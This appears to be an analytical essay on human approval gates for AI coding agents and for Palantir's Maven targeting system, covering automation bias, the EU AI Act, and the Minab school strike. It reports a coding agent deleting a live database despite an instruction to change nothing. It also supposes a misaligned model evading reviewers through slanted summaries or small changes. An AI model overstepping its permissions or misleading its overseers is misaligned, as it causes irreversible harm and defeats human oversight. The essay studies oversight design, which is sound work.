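The software team's calculation depends heavily on the catch rate. If one request in 100,000 is harmful and each approval costs 11 pence, an approver who catches every harmful request pays for itself when the average loss from a harmful request is above about £11,000. That threshold rises to £82,000 at a catch rate of 13.6 per cent and to £220,000 at 5 per cent.

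Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3 per cent contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent of those with the classifier. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode and those doing riskier work may have chosen manual approval.

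Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output. In their review of earlier research, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey found the bias in experts as well as beginners and concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent it.

Showing people fewer prompts might work better. The fall from 17 to 5 per cent in the share of dangerous commands caught suggests that each prompt leaves people with less attention for the next. But the testers missed more than four out of five dangerous commands even early on, so fewer prompts alone would not make people good reviewers.

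Experienced users seem to supervise differently. They approve fewer individual actions, but Anthropic found that they interrupt the agent in about 9 per cent of its turns, compared with 5 per cent for new users. This suggests that many of them still watch what it does. Watching works well when the agent is heading in the wrong direction and someone can undo its last few steps, but nobody can react in time to stop a deletion that takes half a second.

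### Which delays are worth keeping

Friction is most useful where an action is hard to undo and a mistake would do serious damage. If an agent spoils a file in a project that keeps every earlier version, the programmer can restore it in seconds, so a prompt before each edit mostly wastes time. Claude Code's classifier skips edits inside the project folder for this reason. But nobody can take back company passwords once the agent has sent them to an outside server. The classifier should never approve sending private code or secrets to an outsider. A user who wants to do so has to leave the mode that uses the classifier or run the command by hand.

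In a sample of nearly a million actions by agents using Anthropic's models, only 0.8 per cent appeared to be irreversible. If the same share held for the software team, eight of its 1,000 daily requests would be irreversible and need a person to review them. Spending two minutes on each would take 16 minutes a day, compared with 2.8 hours for spending ten seconds on every request.

Picking out the right eight is difficult. An agent may mistake a live database for a test one, and its description of the deletion will then contain the same mistake. A rule tied to the database itself is safer, such as one that requires a person to approve every deletion from a live system, however the agent describes it. Even this rule wouldn't stop a misaligned model from causing harm through a long series of small changes that each look easy to undo.

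*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) reports an experiment in which 199 people made decisions about food with help from an AI that was sometimes wrong. Some participants received the AI's suggestion straight away, along with an explanation. Others had to either decide for themselves before seeing the suggestion, wait for it, or ask for it. These obstacles reduced how often people followed wrong suggestions, but participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced this most. A company that chose between designs by user preference would therefore tend to discard the ones that worked best.

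A visible failure can reverse the pressure to remove checks. In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a live database belonging to the software investor Jason Lemkin, who had told it to change nothing without permission, Fortune reported. His instruction was only text for the model to follow, and no gate enforced it. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, then announced that the company would automatically keep live databases separate from development ones and was working on a mode in which the agent could plan without changing anything. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI similarly began to require monitoring that it had previously left off. Both companies strengthened their checks after the harm became public, as one would expect if people notice the inconvenience of a check long before its benefit.

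### What European law asks of the person

*Article 14* of the European Union's AI Act (European Commission) requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, which takes more than having a person present. The oversight measures must match the risk, the setting and how independently the system acts.

The Act also lists what overseers must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. They must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, watch for signs of malfunction, interpret its output correctly, ignore or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the Act names explicitly.

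By this standard, an "approve" button is not enough. The testers in Anthropic's experiment could refuse any command, but most of them did not effectively oversee the agent. The Act is weaker on how to fix this, because being aware of automation bias does not prevent it. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, also argues that the law's focus on the companies that provide AI systems does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. The number of prompts a person has already answered that day is one such cause.

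The Act is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have each verified it. The second reviewer adds less protection if both reviewers tend to trust the system. Police, migration, border and asylum authorities can be exempt where the requirement is disproportionate under the law.

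None of these duties applies yet. They were due to take effect for many systems on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them days earlier. Under the amended *Article 113*, they apply from 2 December 2027 to systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses, which the National Law Review says includes employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. They apply from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices and machinery. An ordinary coding agent is probably in neither group, so its developer will remain free to decide how much a person has to check.

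## The Maven targeting system: a person between recommendation and strike

Armed forces also use software that recommends actions for people to approve. The main American example is Palantir's Maven Smart System, which the US military uses to choose targets. Nobody can take back a missile strike, so this is the kind of decision that most deserves a person's time.

### From sensor data to a strike order

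Project Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon effort to sort drone footage with computer vision. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that the system now combines radar signals, satellite and drone images, electronic communications and other data into a single picture of the battlefield. Commanders can ask it for a list of radar stations or missile batteries, ranked by importance. Once they pick a target, it proposes which unit should attack, from which direction and with which munitions. After the strike, it can process the damage reports and produce a new list within minutes.

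Anthropic's Claude became part of Maven in late 2024, and accounts of what it does there differ. Klare describes the combined system as generating and ranking target lists. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) describes Claude as scanning and summarising documents, and thinks language models are far from being able to make targeting decisions.

Maven is the proposer here, the people who approve targets are the gate, and the units that fire the weapons are the executor. Klare writes that officers are supposed to review every target before anyone orders a strike. For a fixed target such as a naval base, Albergotti's sources describe several earlier checks. Analysts put the base on a list that US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, has built over decades, and military lawyers scrutinise it. Other reviewers look at the target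 again in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike. If something seems wrong, they can have a computer compare old and new satellite images.

### What US policy requires of the person

The main rule, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023), requires designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that people can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Once activated, an autonomous weapon can select and attack targets by itself. With some exceptions, senior officials must approve such a weapon before formal development and again before the military uses it. A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to attack only what an operator has selected, and it needs no such approval, even if software finds possible targets, points them out to the operator and ranks them.

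A cruise missile fired at a building from Maven's list would probably count as semi-autonomous, because a person chose the building. Maven itself may fall outside the directive, which covers only weapons.

The directive sets no minimum time for a decision, no maximum age for the data and no number of sources to consult. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* quotes a 2018 government paper that calls "appropriate" a flexible term that sets no fixed level. Some flexibility is sensible in a rule that covers both a ship under missile attack and a strike planned weeks ahead, but it also means that a hurried approval can appear to comply. The law of war is stricter, since it requires attackers to verify their targets.

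The department said in a statement in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that the human operator and the chain of command are responsible for the lawful use of any AI tool. This makes clear who is accountable for a mistake, but it gives the operator no way to find one.

The rule may soon become looser. On 5 June 2026, a presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and called for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". A week later, the Democratic senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defense secretary to ask how the new version would guard against mistakes, including faulty recommendations from decision-support software. The update was still pending when Just Security discussed it in July. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, a Senate committee approved a draft defense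 bill that would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law. This would make the phrase harder to remove without making it more precise.

### The first day of the war

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. With Maven's help, the campaign struck more than 1,000 targets within 24 hours, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). That morning a missile also struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh girls' school in the southern city of Minab. O'Connor reports that 156 people died, including 120 children. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults died, according to the television station KEYT.

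Public evidence strongly suggests that the United States hit the school. The New York Times (2026) verified a video of an American Tomahawk missile hitting the naval base beside the school, and its satellite images and other footage indicate that a precision strike damaged the school at about the same time. The Associated Press (2026) reports as fact that at least one US missile hit the school. President Trump said on 7 March that Iran was responsible, but ProPublica noted that he offered no evidence.

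Most public information about the cause comes from unnamed officials. They told reporters in March that a preliminary inquiry had found the United States at fault, probably because of outdated data about the site. Officials also told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to be the cause and that the strike looked like ordinary human error. Later press reports, which O'Connor summarises, also cite ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI.

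These accounts conflict over whether software proposed the school as a target. Klare describes a preliminary assessment in which the school ended up on an AI-generated list without adequate human supervision, though he calls AI's role unclear. Albergotti's sources think the site was probably on the list that people had compiled over decades. If they are right, the mistake predates Maven's use in the war, and Maven at most passed it along.

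As of 26 November, the Pentagon had not released the findings of its investigation into the strike on an Iranian school. It opened the formal investigation in March, according to Michigan Public's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026). The investigating officer submitted a first version of the report in April, according to lawmakers cited by Egypt Independent. In July, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) described pressure from Congress to publish it. An official told reporters that Central Command needed more time because the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps.

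By the end of February, Anthropic was in a public dispute with the Pentagon because it wanted safeguards against the use of its models in domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons (Fortune, 2026). The Pentagon later barred it as a supplier. The safeguard on autonomous weapons would probably not have covered a system like Maven, because a person approves each strike. Palantir has given no sign of wanting to remove people from that decision altogether, according to Albergotti, although people who know its plans say language models might one day choose targets themselves.

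### Time for each target

A day has 86,400 seconds, so 1,000 targets in a day is one every 86 seconds. If *k* teams work in parallel for *H* hours on *N* targets, the average time for each target is

*t* = *kH* / *N*

One team working around the clock would have under a minute and a half per target. Twenty teams would have about 29 minutes.

Only part of this calculation rests on reported facts. Press reports put *N* at more than 1,000 and the duration of the strikes at 24 hours, although the count appears to cover a joint campaign and may include Israeli strikes. Nobody has published the number of teams, how long they spent on each target, or how much of the review they had finished before the war began. If the whole review took place over the preceding two days, each team had twice as long. So the calculation does not show that anyone spent 86 seconds, or 29 minutes, on the school. Steven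 Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that the time available for review is "exceedingly small", but gave no figure.

The pace later fell. The White House counted more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, an average of about 340 a day. At that rate, twenty teams would have had about 84 minutes per target.

The formula also gives the number of reviewers an army would need. Spending an hour on each of 1,000 targets within a day would take about 42 teams working at any moment, or 125 teams in eight-hour shifts. Albergotti describes thousands of people already gathering intelligence and analysing images for target lists, so the time available for review depends partly on how many reviewers an army chooses to employ. Turse (2026) reported in *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* that the Pentagon had cut some of the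 relevant staff, including key people who worked on protecting civilians, and had developed an AI assistant to speed up the work.

Reviewers could also divide their time unevenly. Twenty teams have 480 hours a day between them. If they spent five minutes on each of 900 simple targets, such as radar stations in open desert, they would have about four hours for each of the other 100. But somebody has to decide which targets are simple, and that decision usually depends on the existing record. If the record lists a school as part of a naval base, the school may well get a five-minute review.

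### What a reviewer could have checked

The school building had once belonged to the base. A wall had separated it from the base since 2015, and it had its own entrances by early 2016, according to an analysis of satellite images in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). An outdoor play area was visible on Google Earth. Albergotti adds that an internet search could have revealed the school, which also appeared in Iranian business listings.

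The relevant facts were therefore about ten years old and public. A reviewer who asked when an analyst had last confirmed the building's use might have found the mistake in minutes by checking a recent image or a public map. The case was still harder than that of an isolated school, because buildings on the same block belonged to the naval arm of Iran's Revolutionary Guard and were lawful targets.

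According to Albergotti, reviewers who did not compare old images with new ones had little reason to doubt the record. Such reviewers add very little protection. Suppose, to use an invented rate, that one in every 1,000 entries on a target list is a civilian building with an outdated label. A list of 13,000 targets would then include 13 such buildings. If reviewers only confirm that each proposal matches the record, they will approve all 13, however long they take. If they also consult an independent source that exposes nine errors in ten, they will approve only one or two. The building firm's payment gate has the same weakness when the supplier file is wrong.

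More time therefore helps only if people use it to check other sources. Automation bias makes that less likely. Nguyen warns in *Who May Command?* (2026) that reviewers who get more requests than they can examine end up just clicking to approve.

The government may already have had some of the missing information. The Decoder, citing newspaper reports, says the military missed a note identifying the site as a school. If so, connecting databases better might have helped more than adding another approval. The Decoder also reports that some targeting experts want software to compare each target with services such as Google Maps and send any mismatch to a person. This would be another use of AI in targeting, but it would give the reviewer evidence from outside the original record.

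A fixed rule could also help, such as one that blocks any building in a town from moving forward as a target unless an analyst has compared recent images of it within the past six months. A program can check that date exactly, so the rule would hold however busy the reviewers were, but it would not help if the analyst had compared the images carelessly. Larry Lewis, who has advised the State and Defense Departments on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for features that protect civilians, and so they don't get them.

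### How much of the fault lies with the software?

People made similar mistakes long before Maven. In 1988 the crew of the US warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people, and investigators blamed human error. Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, recalls an American strike on an Afghan medical facility that killed at least 42 people in 2015, and another in 2021 that killed ten civilians after the military misidentified them. Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make the Minab mistake, because it can compare far more images and documents than human analysts can. This is plausible if someone asks the system to make the comparison, but there is no public evidence that anyone did.

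Speed also has military value. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said AI tools helped American leaders decide "faster than the enemy can react". Early in a war, an extra half-hour of review could give an enemy missile launcher time to fire at a US base and kill people there.

That argument is strongest for launchers and other targets that move. The base at Minab had been in the same place for years. Surprise may be a good reason to strike hundreds of fixed targets on the same morning, but the military could have checked them in the months before.

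Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) falls between the two positions, arguing that AI did not necessarily create the faulty intelligence but turned it into decisions faster and left fewer chances to verify it. Nearly all the reporting is consistent with the claim about the intelligence's origin. The claim about speed and verification is a reasonable concern about Maven in general, but nobody can confirm it for Minab without knowing when reviewers saw the target and for how long.

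Software that makes targeting more accurate can still lead to more mistaken strikes if it increases the total number of strikes. If it halves the rate of mistakes but allows four times as many strikes, the number of mistaken strikes doubles. The public cannot do this calculation for Iran because the Pentagon has not disclosed how many of the 13,000 targets were mistakes. One known disaster is not enough to show whether Maven's error rate is higher or lower than that of human planners.

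Nobody alleges that a misaligned model was involved. On the present evidence, the school could have been on the list even if Maven worked exactly as its designers intended. Minab is therefore evidence that leaving the final decision to a person does not prevent serious harm, even when nothing in the system is trying to cause it. It is not direct evidence of how reviewers would handle a model that was trying to mislead them. They would probably do worse, since the model could choose what to include in its summaries.

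Lewis thinks the biggest risk is that nobody checks the results, because a military that doesn't assess its strikes can't tell whether its tools are making things better or worse. OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI all published detailed accounts of their incidents within months, which let outsiders identify the open connections and missed alerts. Almost nine months after the strike on Minab, the public still could not tell whether the database, the software or the review most urgently needed fixing.
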